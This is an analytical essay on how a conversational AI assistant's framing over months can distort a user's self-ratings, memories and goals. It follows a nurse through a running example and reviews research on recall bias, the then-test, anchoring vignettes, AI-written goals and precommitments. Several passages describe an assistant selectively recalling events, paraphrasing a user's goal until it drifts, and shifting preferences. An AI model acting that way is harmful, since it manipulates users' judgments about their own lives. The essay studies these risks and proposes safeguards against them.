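Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How Pleasant Was Your Childhood?*, showed that people may form even a judgment about their whole childhood on the spot. They asked 395 students to write down either four events from between the ages of five and ten, which is easy for most people, or twelve, which is hard. The students then read a short paragraph about memory. One version suggested that pleasant periods fade because there is little in them to dwell on, and the other that unpleasant periods fade because people avoid thinking about them. The students then answered five questions about how happy their childhood had been, which the researchers combined into a score from −11 to 19.

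Students who had struggled to list twelve events gave their childhood an average score of 11.96 if they had read that pleasant periods fade from memory, and 10.20 if they had read that unpleasant ones do. Apparently they noticed that remembering was difficult and used what they had read to interpret why. Among students who had listed only four events, the difference was reversed (9.82 against 10.58) but not statistically significant.

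The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just reached significance. The researchers measured it within minutes, so it may not have lasted. The students also chose which events to recall, while the nurse's assistant picks events for her. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people rely on how easily memories come to mind than that a particular selection of memories will change a rating. But selecting events probably also makes them easier to recall. After six months of hearing about good shifts, the nurse will recall them easily, and she may take that ease as a sign that there were many.

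Encouragement could backfire for the same reason. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers and a colleague, people who recalled twelve childhood events rated their memory of childhood as less complete than people who recalled four. If the assistant asks the nurse to list twelve shifts she handled well, she may struggle after the sixth and decide she seldom copes, even though she has just remembered more good shifts than usual.

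### When the encouragement works

Suppose the good-shift version's encouragement really makes the nurse more confident. She stops dreading handovers and asks to lead shifts she used to avoid. She now answers 7, whereas under the hard-shift version she would have stayed anxious and answered 4. Is the 7 contaminated by the encouragement, or is it correct?

Her rating is correct but not independent, because the framing changed her actual state and the rating accurately reflects that change. Vanier and colleagues would not call this response shift, because the score and the state changed together. Goldin and Reck would not call it a framing effect either, since they reserve the term for features of a situation that change people's choices without changing their preferences. In their example, someone picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, and the season isn't a frame because it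 changes which one the person prefers.

A framing gap can therefore include a real benefit as well as distortion. In the worked example, the anchor reduced the gap from 0.8 points to 0.3, a protection score of 62.5%. If nurses who used the good-shift version really are coping better by an average of 0.3 points, the anchor has removed all the distortion. A score of 100% would then be worse, because it would hide that one version helped people more.

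*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes a similar distinction for a simulated system that recommends articles. It treats changing users' preferences as improper, but winning their loyalty through good service as acceptable. Removing the system's incentive to change preferences slowed preference drift and left loyalty unaffected. The equivalent for self-reports would be to leave real changes in the user's state alone and block the other four routes. That is easier in a simulation, where the programmer can see users' preferences directly.

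Users often can't tell the routes apart themselves. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed twenty people who use AI for companionship. One said, "So I am more confident", but could not say whether the confidence came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it.

The wording of the question also matters. If a survey asks the nurse how confident she feels, her feeling largely determines the correct answer, whatever produced it. If it asks how well she is coping, she could feel confident and still be exhausted, so her 7 may combine a real gain in confidence with an overestimate of everything else. Even an accurate 7 doesn't determine whether she should stay in nursing, because that also depends on whether her earlier or later values should take priority.

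### Four questions about any safeguard

The same four questions apply to every safeguard:

1. Which routes does it block? If the nurse gives her rating on paper to someone she will never meet, she has less reason to please the assistant, but the good shifts may still come to mind first.
2. What influence still reaches it? Her partner's opinion seems to come from outside the conversations, but he may have spent months listening to her repeat the assistant's summaries.
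3. Who can alter it? The nurse could reword an old diary entry so that it fits how she sees herself now, and a company could change what its app shows her about the past.
4. What does it cost the user? This cost, or friction, includes time, attention, privacy and any help she has to forgo. A ten-minute questionnaire after every night shift might produce excellent data for a week, until she stops filling it in.

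## Baseline self-ratings recorded before use

Before she first opens the app in January, the nurse could rate how well she is coping from 0 to 10, write the number and the date on paper, and keep it. In June she could rate herself again and compare the two numbers, without having to remember how she felt in January.

A single rating is a weak baseline because people often turn to an assistant during a bad week. Three or four ratings spread over two weeks would give a fairer starting point.

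### Why a record beats recollection

In a study published in 1984 as *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross asked students to rate their study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterwards the students tried to recall their first ratings. Those who had taken the course recalled lower ratings than they had given, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course didn't raise anyone's grades, but the students who took it believed they had improved, apparently in part because they had revised their starting point downwards.

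Ross proposed in 1989 that people remember what they were like by working backwards from how they are now. They are guided by implicit theories, unspoken beliefs about which of their attributes stay the same and what makes the others change. Someone who believes that a trait never changes will therefore remember the past as more like the present than it was.

Such beliefs can also make people remember the past as better than it was. In *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, people in every age group remembered their health five years earlier as better than people five years younger rated their current health. People expect health to decline with age, so they may have inferred that they used to be healthier. The results could also have other explanations, such as people forgetting bad experiences faster than good ones.

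An assistant could supply a theory of this kind. Leith, Ward and colleagues (2014) point out in *Changing theories of change* that experimenters can alter people's beliefs about whether traits such as intelligence can change, and that feedback from parents or teachers can also affect those beliefs.

Even useful help may distort the nurse's memory. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people reconstruct past feelings partly from how they now interpret the events, so the more their interpretation has changed, the less accurately they remember what they felt. Cognitive reframing changes that interpretation on purpose, so she may feel better about her bad shifts and also forget how bad they felt.

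Memory also drifts without coaching. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* (Stroom, 2025), 772 Dutch employees working from home rated their productivity, stress and other aspects of work in June 2020. Five months later they rated themselves again, and also rated June from memory. On all five scales, the recalled scores were lower than those recorded in June, and closer to people's current scores than to the June ones. The changes people remembered between dates were more consistent than the levels, so recollection may still be some guide to the direction of change, although recollections can be consistent and still wrong.

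### What retelling does to memory

The nurse will also have spent six months describing her shifts to the assistant. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000), 75 students read a story about a first week with two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable, nine annoying and nine neutral things. Some students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, others wrote to the housing office to complain about one, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story. Students who had complained remembered more annoying acts by the roommate they had complained about than by the other. Recommending a roommate had no reliable similar effect.

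This is partly because people remember what they have just rehearsed, but another experiment suggests that the slant matters too. Students read about a murder with two suspects, and some wrote a prosecutor's speech against one of them. Their speeches mentioned no more incriminating facts than other students' neutral accounts did. Yet the speechwriters later recalled more incriminating facts about the suspect they had accused than about the other, while the neutral writers showed no such difference. The speechwriters' mistakes also tended to count against the accused.

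Several of these effects were only marginally significant, and the stories were about fictional people. In the first experiment, the students also rated both roommates on qualities such as sociability and messiness, and the slant of their letters did not shift those ratings in the expected direction, which should reassure the nurse. A biased retelling can apparently change which events people remember without changing their overall opinion of the people involved, at least after twenty minutes.

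### The problem behind the then-test

A written baseline protects against faulty memory, but it is less useful if the user's standards change. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* found that novice helpers improved on objective measures after training but did not rate their own skills higher. They may have learned what good helping looks like and started judging themselves more strictly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people they practised on didn't rate them higher either.

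The then-test is meant to correct for changes in the standards people use to rate themselves. People rate their past and present selves on the same day, so they presumably apply the same standard to both. Researchers treat the difference between these two ratings as the real change, and the difference between the new rating of the past self and the original baseline as the change in standards.

A then-test, which asks people to rate their starting point in retrospect, works only if they remember it correctly and use the same standard for that rating and their current one. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions, before radiotherapy and again about six weeks later. The then-test is supposed to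 improve on comparing the original and current ratings, but patients used different standards of comparison for the then-test and the current rating in 83 cases, and for the original and current ratings in only 70.

Asking patients to rate their earlier state from memory, in a then-test, worked no better. Patients referred to the same period as they had originally, and described it in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One woman had first answered that she worried "very much", thinking of the time before her diagnosis. Looking back, she answered "a little", thinking of the time after it. The researchers' criteria were strict, though, because they counted a patient's standard as changed if she judged her past by comparing it with the present, which is arguably what a then-test requires.

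In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026), 171 people rated their knee before ligament surgery on scales from 0 to 100. One and two years later, most of them rated it again, both as it was then and as they remembered it before surgery. On average, they remembered their knee as 3 to 18 points worse than they had originally rated it, depending on the scale and the year. For symptoms such as stiffness and swelling, the average rating recorded before surgery was 64, but the average rating from memory was 49 after one year and 47 after two. The gap was larger at two years than at one on all six scales.

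These patients may have forgotten how their knee used to feel, or they may have learned what a good knee feels like and lowered their rating of the old one. Marmura and colleagues favour the second explanation. They cite interviews in which patients who saw their original scores did not accept them as the truth and said that their frame of reference had changed. But patients who had unknowingly misremembered would probably be just as sure. The researchers accept that the gap probably includes some recall error and that no valid method can separate this from a changed frame of reference. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, ten of which raised alternative explanations such as recall bias.

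People can also remember their starting level as higher than they rated it at the time. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, 335 people on peer-taught medical courses rated themselves on 35 skills. Their then-test ratings differed significantly from their original ratings for 23 of the skills, and were higher for 22 of those.

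*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that critics dismiss the then-test too easily, because beliefs about change and the wish to justify one's efforts affect ordinary ratings too. That is a fair point about the nurse's June rating, but her January rating can't reflect anything the assistant told her between February and June.

### When the two methods disagree

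Suppose the nurse is coping equally well in January and June, and in January she accurately rates her coping as 5. Over six months, the assistant's framing loosens her standard by one point, so in June she rates the same state as 6. The framing also makes her remember January as worse than it was, as a state she would have rated 3 at the time. When she takes the then-test, she judges that remembered state by her looser standard and rates it 4.

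| Method | January | June | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded baseline | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Then-test | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Truth | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The looser standard adds a point to both of the ratings she makes in June, so it cancels out of the then-test, as intended. The then-test is still wrong by two points because she remembers January as two points worse than it was. The recorded baseline avoids that error but includes the full one-point change in her standard. In general:

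gain from recorded baseline = true change + change in standard

gain from then-test = true change − error in memory

Here the change in standard is +1 and the error in memory is −2. With different numbers, the then-test could be the better method. If the nurse had remembered January correctly as a 5, she would have rated it a 6 in the then-test, and the apparent gain would correctly have been 0.

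Using both methods doesn't solve the problem, because they give two results and there are three unknowns: the true change, the change in standard and the error in memory. Her then-test is a point lower than her baseline, so a researcher using the usual calculation would conclude that her standard had become one point stricter, when it had become one point looser.

The record therefore shows how she rated herself in January but not what standard she used. To interpret the rating in June, she needs some way to tell whether her standard has changed.

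### Holding the standard still

Changes in a user's standards affect answers to concrete questions less. "How many nights did you sleep through this week?" requires less interpretation than "How are you coping?" In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, people's judgments of whether their finances had changed over the past year closely matched changes in the household income they had reported each year.

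But a question can sound concrete and still depend on a standard. One of the questions the cancer patients answered least consistently was whether they had trouble taking a short walk, perhaps because people can disagree about what counts as "trouble" or "short". Concrete questions also cover less, since the nurse could sleep through every night and still dread going to work.

A user who rates how well she is coping can also describe her situation in her own words, which can preserve what she meant by the rating. In January she might write, "By the time the children are home I have nothing left, and I sit in the car for ten minutes before I can go in." In June she can see from this that coping had included having energy for her children, and she can check whether she still sits in the car.

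The nurse may not recognise herself in the January page, though. In the first experiment in Libby and Eibach's *Looking Back in Time*, twelve students recalled events from high school. They pictured 60% of the events as an onlooker would when the events related to the part of themselves that had changed most, compared with 33% when the events related to the part that had changed least. If the assistant has persuaded the nurse that she has changed a great deal, she may read the page as if someone else had written it. A specific detail like the ten minutes in the car would be harder to reinterpret than a general statement that she was struggling.

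The most direct check on her standard is an anchoring vignette, a fixed description of another person that the user rates each time she rates herself. For example:

"Maria works nights on a busy ward. She makes no serious mistakes, but she sleeps five hours a day and has stopped seeing her friends. How well is she coping, from 0 to 10?"

Maria never changes, so if the nurse gives her a 5 in January and a 6 in June, the nurse's standard has probably loosened by a point. In the worked example, subtracting that point from the nurse's own June rating brings it from 6 back to 5, which removes the false gain without relying on her memory of January.

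The correction depends on two assumptions. The nurse must judge Maria by the same standard she applies to herself, and she must understand the description the same way both times. The assistant could easily undermine the first, since it has spent six months encouraging the nurse and has never mentioned Maria. If she has become more lenient only toward herself, she will still give Maria a 5, and the vignette will not reveal the change. The second could fail if her ward has been short of staff all spring and five hours' sleep no longer seems so bad.

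People's ratings also vary by a point or so for no particular reason, so three or four vignettes, ranging from someone who is barely managing to someone who is doing well, would give a steadier estimate than one. The nurse could also record where she would place herself among them, such as above Maria but below a colleague who sleeps well and still enjoys the job. The method is promising in principle, but researchers have seldom studied it for this purpose. Of the 14 studies in the review by Schick-Makaroff and colleagues, only one, of people with psoriasis, explored using vignettes to measure response shift.

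With any of these methods, the nurse should make her June ratings before she looks at the January ones. *A pre-illness reference reminder alters cross-sectional patient-reported outcome responses* reports that surgical patients rated their current health as worse if a short reminder had first prompted them to think about what their health was like before they became ill. Rereading the January ratings could similarly shift the nurse's June ratings up or down, depending on what she finds. If the January ratings change her mind, she can add a second rating and keep both.

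### Starting late

Someone who has already used an assistant for a year can't record a pre-use baseline. A self-rating recorded today will still help them detect changes over the next six months, but it won't show how the assistant has already affected their standards or their view of themselves.

Old material may fill part of the gap. The nurse might have a diary, messages to her sister or notes from a staff appraisal. Her first messages to the assistant could also be useful, because they are dated and mostly in her own words, even if some answer its questions. She should choose material by date instead of by topic, for example by rereading everything she wrote to her sister in the first two weeks of January. A search for "exhausted" will return only passages that mention exhaustion, and if she asks the assistant to pick the relevant passages, it will be selecting her memories again.

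When no records survive, researchers have to ask people to remember. *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix* used a then-test, asking current members of an American community for sober, active living how they had felt when they joined. The study acknowledges the risk of recall bias. *Measuring Outcomes in Evaluations of Interventions to Prevent Youth Crime and Violence* describes another method, the transition question, which names a starting date and asks whether something now happens more often, less often or about as often, and then by how much.

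Naming a date may help people think of the right period, but their answers will still depend on how much they believe they have changed. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues consider the then-test useful for measuring change as people experience it, and a late baseline is best read the same way. If the nurse says in June that she has come a long way since January, that is good evidence that she feels she has made progress, but much weaker evidence of how she was in January.

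### Protection and friction

A baseline blocks only one of the five ways framing can affect the nurse's report, which is by changing her memory of how she started. If her state really improves, her June rating will rise, as it should. But it can also rise because her standards have loosened, because good shifts come readily to mind, or because she wants to please.

This limits how much the baseline can reduce the framing gap. If researchers ask nurses directly how much better they are coping than in January, the two versions of the assistant can affect both their view of the present and their memory of January. Subtracting a recorded baseline removes the effect on memory. It does not change the gap between their June ratings unless the nurses read the old record before they answer.

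A baseline kept on paper in a drawer is safe from the assistant's developer, but the nurse could lose or rewrite it. Emailing herself a dated copy would make later changes easy to spot. A baseline stored in the assistant's app is less secure because the company controls what she sees, as it does with memory logs.

A few ratings, a one-paragraph description and some vignettes might take half an hour in all, but the user has to do them before she has any reason to think she will need them. Waiting a fortnight to collect several ratings also means a fortnight without the assistant's help. Someone who is having a terrible week shouldn't wait, and one honest rating on the first day is still better than one recalled months later. The description also carries a privacy risk, since she may not want her manager to find a frank account of how badly she is coping.

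## Goals and commitments the user writes before extended use

A self-rating from January records how well the nurse thought she was coping, but not what she hoped would change. If she also writes that down before her first conversation, she can check in June whether it happened. Her page could contain three kinds of statement:

- A goal describes what she wants: "I want to finish a week of shifts with some energy left for my children."
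- A success criterion describes what would show that she got it: "In June I read to the children on at least 15 evenings, going by the ticks on the kitchen calendar."
- A precommitment describes what she will do if she drifts away from the goal: "If I manage fewer than ten evenings two months running, I will book an appointment with a careers adviser, even if I feel fine about the job."

The goal alone is easy to reinterpret. After six months of hearing about good shifts, she might decide that being cheerful at breakfast counts as having energy for her children. The criterion leaves less room for this. If she rates her coping as 7 and then finds seven ticks on the June calendar, she can see that something she wanted in January hasn't happened, whatever she now means by coping. The precommitment is there in case she sees the seven ticks and finds a reason to dismiss them.

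### Letting a model write the goals

An assistant could write all three statements in seconds, and they would probably look better than hers. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested how having a model write people's goals affects their motivation. They asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and frustrating, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals, a management checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from each person's reflection, and the person retyped them word for word so that both groups had to type.

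The model's goals scored much higher on the checklist, averaging 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. A second language model did this scoring, and human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But people cared less about the model's goals. On seven-point scales, psychological ownership, the feeling that the goals were their own, averaged 4.19 for the model's goals and 6.22 for self-written ones, while commitment averaged 4.53 and 6.05. People were also less confident of achieving the model's goals, although the researchers had predicted that clearer goals would make them at least as confident.

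Two weeks later, 332 participants came back. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those who had received goals written by the model. The first group also remembered their goals more accurately, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them.

Participants saw their original goals, said whether they had taken at least one concrete action toward each, and described the action if they said yes, but nobody checked these self-reports. People may be more willing to claim progress on a goal that feels like their own. Vaguer goals are also easier to act on, since a salad counts toward "eat better" but not toward "cook three vegetarian dinners a week". The gap of 26 percentage points seems too large for these effects to explain entirely, but the true gap could be much smaller.

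### Was ownership the reason?

Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference ownership explained. The analysis estimates how much the model's authorship lowered ownership, and how much likelier people with more ownership were to act than others in the same group. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that seems to come from lower ownership. For follow-through, this was 32% of the total effect, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. For commitment, importance and confidence, it was between 84% and 108%. (The share can exceed 100% if the rest of the effect is in the opposite direction.) The formal quality of the goals explained none of the difference in these three ratings.

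The researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership people felt. They measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so acting can't have produced it. A third factor could still explain both ownership and action, although the researchers take the timing to settle the causal direction. If GPT-5.2 misread someone's reflection and suggested a goal that didn't suit them, the poor fit would make that person feel less ownership and do less about the goal. The high percentages for the ratings are also less impressive than they look, because agreeing that "these are my goals" is close to agreeing that a goal "reflects what I truly want."

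The loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with little general confidence in their abilities than for people with a lot. If the nurse doubts herself, she is probably more tempted to let the assistant write her page and more likely to stop caring about what is on it.

### A coach that asks questions

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach running on Claude Sonnet, which asked about their background and priorities and helped them formulate goals. A second group answered written questions on much the same topics but got no replies. The third group only typed in their goals.

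Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I have made a lot of progress toward my goal" on a seven-point scale. Reported progress averaged 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. It was significantly higher with the coach than with no support (d = 0.33, p = 0.016), but reported progress with the questionnaire did not differ significantly from that with the coach (p = 0.54) or with no support (p = 0.076).

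The comparison may have slightly favored the questionnaire. Participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on it, and 53 of those assigned to it quit during the first session, far more than in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually persistent. The final analysis included only 323 of the original 517 participants.

People who used the coach felt more accountable, meaning they expected to have to answer to the system for what they did. The researchers' mediation analysis suggests that this raised their reported progress relative to the questionnaire group, although the overall difference between the groups was close to zero. Feeling accountable to a chatbot could make people work harder, but it could also make them report more progress than they had made, answering to suit whoever asks (the nurse's fifth route from framing to report). A two-week trial that measures progress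 by self-report can't separate these effects.

The coach also changed what people wrote about. About 40% of the goals from its conversations had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% in the group without support and 11% in the questionnaire group. The coach was instructed to follow users' lead if they cared more about something other than careers, so it may well have uncovered what mattered to them. But another coach with different instructions might have led the same people to other goals.

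### Which help to accept

Together, the two trials suggest that it is fairly safe for an assistant to help users set goals by asking questions, but not by writing the goals for them. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, all participants chose their own goals, and those who used the coach were about as committed to theirs as everyone else. In the other trial, participants who received goals from GPT-5.2 had no say in them. Chi and colleagues accordingly recommend that tools begin with the user's own draft and suggest revisions. However, the trials used different models, goals and measures, and neither compared asking users questions with writing goals for them.

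The nurse has another reason to write her own sentences. A goal that the assistant wrote in January is already in the assistant's terms, so she can't use it to check whether she has adopted those terms since. She might not remember who wrote it. GPT-5.2 was instructed to write goals in the first person, "as if the user wrote them themselves".

The questionnaire looks like the best choice for her. It led to about as much reported progress as the coach, and she can answer similar questions on paper. She could write about her working life so far, what gives her energy, what matters most now, and what is likely to get in the way. In the last step of the trial's questionnaire, people checked whether they wanted each goal or only thought they should want it. That seems a good question for someone wondering whether to leave nursing.

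### How a precommitment works

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* retells the story behind the best-known kind of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' deadly song, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begs. Because he can predict how the song will change his judgment, he decides beforehand what should happen and relies on people who can't hear the song to carry it out. The nurse's sister, who never talks to the assistant, could likewise hold the nurse to what she decided beforehand.

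Psychiatry has developed this idea furthest. A psychiatric advance directive records what care a person wants in a future mental health crisis. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, the person also consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in circumstances they describe. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive in those circumstances. Someone with bipolar disorder may want one because during a manic episode they tend to refuse the treatment they would choose when well.

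The best evidence concerns ordinary directives. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) followed 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been hospitalized involuntarily within the past year. Half, chosen at random, received a directive form and the offer of help from a peer worker, someone who has experienced mental illness and is trained to support others. Over the next year, 27.0% of them had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. These figures came from hospital records rather than self-report.

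The directives may have worked more by persuasion than by force. All 79 people in the control group who went into hospital had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 53 of the 70 in the directive group, which suggests that more people in the directive group agreed to go. Just over half of the directive group completed a directive, and only 29 people used one in a crisis. Conversations with a peer worker may have helped by themselves, since the researchers did not introduce the control group to a peer worker.

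Other summaries of the evidence differ on the size of the effect. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance statements reduced involuntary admissions by 25% and 23%. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports only a weak association across six trials of shared decision-making, a broader category that includes crisis plans.

Commitments outside medicine have a mixed record. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which American adults could set daily time limits for the social media apps on their phones. Of those with access to the feature, 89% used it, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. The researchers had guided participants in choosing limits that matched their stated ideals, and they expect the feature alone would have reduced use less.

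People make commitments they don't keep or don't need. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes a review that found that often more than half of those who adopted a commitment failed to follow through, and many paid a penalty. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Hardly anyone needs both, so agreeing to a commitment is weak evidence that a person has thought it through.

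### Who decides that the moment has come

A precommitment takes effect only when someone notices that its conditions apply. In a study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands with experience of such directives, including seven patients. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient found it hard to tell when excitement was turning into something worse. Another patient recalled that when her sister phoned staff to say the patient was getting ill, they replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong. Within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

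The nurse would have the same trouble with "if I stop coping", especially if her idea of coping has changed. A condition like "fewer than ten ticks in a month" is much easier to judge. Her sister could look at the calendar on the first of each month and tell her whether it has been met. The assistant might count more reliably than either of them, but it shouldn't judge whether she has drifted, because she wrote the page partly to check on its influence.

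The choice of person also matters because relatives and professionals may have interests of their own, which is one reason Tinland and colleagues used peer workers. The nurse's ward manager is short of staff and has a reason to discourage her from retraining, so her sister would probably be a better choice.

The comparison with psychiatry doesn't justify forcing the nurse to follow her earlier decision. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* describes the main worry about these directives as the difficulty of being certain that a person's capacity to decide is impaired when others overrule them. The nurse can make her own decisions throughout, so her precommitment should oblige her only to look at the question again. Seeing a careers adviser does this without committing her to leave her job, and leaves open whether the January self should prevail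 over the June one.

It is hard to decide how strict any such arrangement should be. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on tools that limit screen time: users easily get round the weak ones and often abandon the strong ones in frustration. A reminder from a person, such as a sister who asks about the appointment, is harder to dismiss than a pop-up and less annoying than a locked phone.

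### When it lapses and how to change it

Dutch law offers a useful model for the remaining rules. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) explains that an independent doctor must first confirm that the person is able to make the decision. The directive must then state when involuntary treatment should start, what it should consist of, the longest it may last, and what would end it early. The paper also notes that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, while van Melle and colleagues heard that a crisis can develop within days, so a safeguard with too much procedure may come too late.

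The nurse's page could lapse at the end of the year unless she renews it, and sooner if she changes wards, falls ill or loses someone close to her. Without an end date, it would keep binding her to plans she has forgotten making. Patients and staff in the Dutch interviews also worried about directives that nobody updates.

She also needs a way to change her mind before then. She could write the new version and her reason for it on paper, without the assistant, wait two weeks, and adopt the change if she still agrees. The old version would stay on the page with its date. The app limits in the experiment described by Allcott and colleagues had a shorter delay, with new limits taking effect the next day.

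A waiting period works well against a passing mood but less well against six months of selective reminders, because the assistant will still be bringing up good shifts during the two weeks, and she may agree with the change more at the end than at the start. She could avoid discussing the subject with the assistant until she has decided, but she would lose whatever help it would have given.

Because the reason is written down, her sister can examine it. "My mother has moved in and now reads to the children" describes an event that anyone can confirm, so the criterion should change. "I have realised that coping is about professional growth" describes a new way of looking at things, which may be a real insight or a phrase she has picked up from the assistant, and she might want to talk it over with someone before adopting it. She shouldn't have to wait at all if her reason is to stop something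 harmful.

### When the assistant restates the goal

Suppose the nurse types her goal into the app in January to get help with it. The assistant may first call it "having energy for your children", then "protecting your energy" in March and "setting boundaries at work" in May. Each paraphrase is a fair version of the one before, but she could meet the last one by declining extra shifts, even if she never spent an evening reading.

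Some software restates users' goals by design. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that keeps people on task at their computers. A user types an intention such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions about it and then writes a clarified version. Every two seconds, the system compares what is on the screen with the clarified version and scores how far the user has strayed. In a three-week trial with 22 people, users strayed 10.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% with a simple reminder, although a language model also estimated these percentages.

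Clarifying the goal is useful here because "study" is too vague to check a screen against, and users can correct the system when it misjudges them. But an assistant that both rewrites the goal and reports progress toward it could truthfully tell the nurse that she is doing well by a standard she never set. This risk is small over an afternoon but grows over six months. To prevent this, she can keep the original goal on paper and compare it word for word with the assistant's version. She could also ask the assistant to quote the goal instead of summarising it, though she would still need the paper copy to check the quotation.

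### How much protection to expect

Early goals mainly guard against changes in standards and priorities, because they record some of what the nurse meant by coping. A criterion that requires counting may also help with salience, since she has to check the calendar before she thinks of an example. The goals do little to help her remember how she felt in January, and they don't stop her from giving a polite answer in a survey. Like the baseline, the page won't narrow the framing gap in June ratings if she rereads it only after giving her rating, but it gives her something separate to compare that rating with.

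Even this is extrapolation, because neither goal-setting trial exposed people to slanted selections from their own lives. The trials therefore don't show that a goal in the user's own words resists an assistant's framing. People remember such goals better, which might help the nurse notice when the assistant's version differs. But someone who cares about a goal also has more reason to believe they have reached it. No one knows how long the sense of ownership lasts, either. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, commitment to self-written goals fell by 0.41 points in two weeks, though it stayed more than a point above commitment to goals the model wrote.

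The assistant will still have some influence. It can talk about one goal and neglect another, and the nurse can tick off 15 evenings of reading that she did half asleep. She can also reword the page herself, which is a reason to give her sister a dated copy.

The page takes perhaps half an hour to write, and many users probably won't finish it, given that 53 people gave up on a 20-minute questionnaire. Users who write it alone also don't get the assistant's help in making their goals specific. Her sister will learn that she is thinking of leaving nursing, which she may not be ready to tell anyone. If the calendar has only seven ticks by June, the page may also make her feel that she has failed, even though the cause was short staffing over the winter.

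## How much authority an earlier statement should have

In January the nurse wrote that she wanted some energy left for her children in the evenings. Suppose that in June she says what matters most to her is becoming a senior nurse, and that the evenings no longer bother her much. Her January goal favours retraining and her June one favours staying. One argument for following the January statement goes like this:

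1. She made it before the assistant could influence her.
2. A statement free of that influence is better evidence of what she values.
3. So where it conflicts with a later statement, it should prevail.

### What the earlier self knew

The January statement is free of the assistant's influence, but not of other influences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, the company they keep and the questions they answer. The nurse may have written her page in a week when everyone on the ward was talking about burnout, or just after a friend had left the profession. The page is still useful as a check on the assistant, but her January preferences weren't necessarily more her own than her June ones.

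She also knew less in January. She hadn't yet led a shift, and she may have been depressed or worn out after Christmas. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users over months of conversation, starts from the observation that preferences often change after major life events. An old statement can therefore be honest but out of date, or it can be a fluke. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral judgments but discount random variation. A single page can't show whether a later difference is a legitimate change or random variation.

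The January page is independent of the assistant's framing, but it could still be wrong. It is better evidence than the June statement only if the framing has distorted the user's self-assessment since January more than experience has improved it.

### When ideals change

Even perfect evidence of what the nurse valued in January wouldn't settle what she should do in June. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. If past desires counted as much as present ones, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, which he thinks most people would find hard to believe.

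An earlier desire has even less authority when someone has changed their mind about what is worth wanting, because it rested on a judgment they now reject. Parfit makes an exception for changes that are a corruption. People should trust their later values more if they expect to grow wiser, and their earlier ones more if they expect their judgment to decline. He notes that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. But he sees no general reason to expect decline rather than improvement, so no one can tell from the date on the nurse's page whether six months with the assistant have educated or corrupted her.

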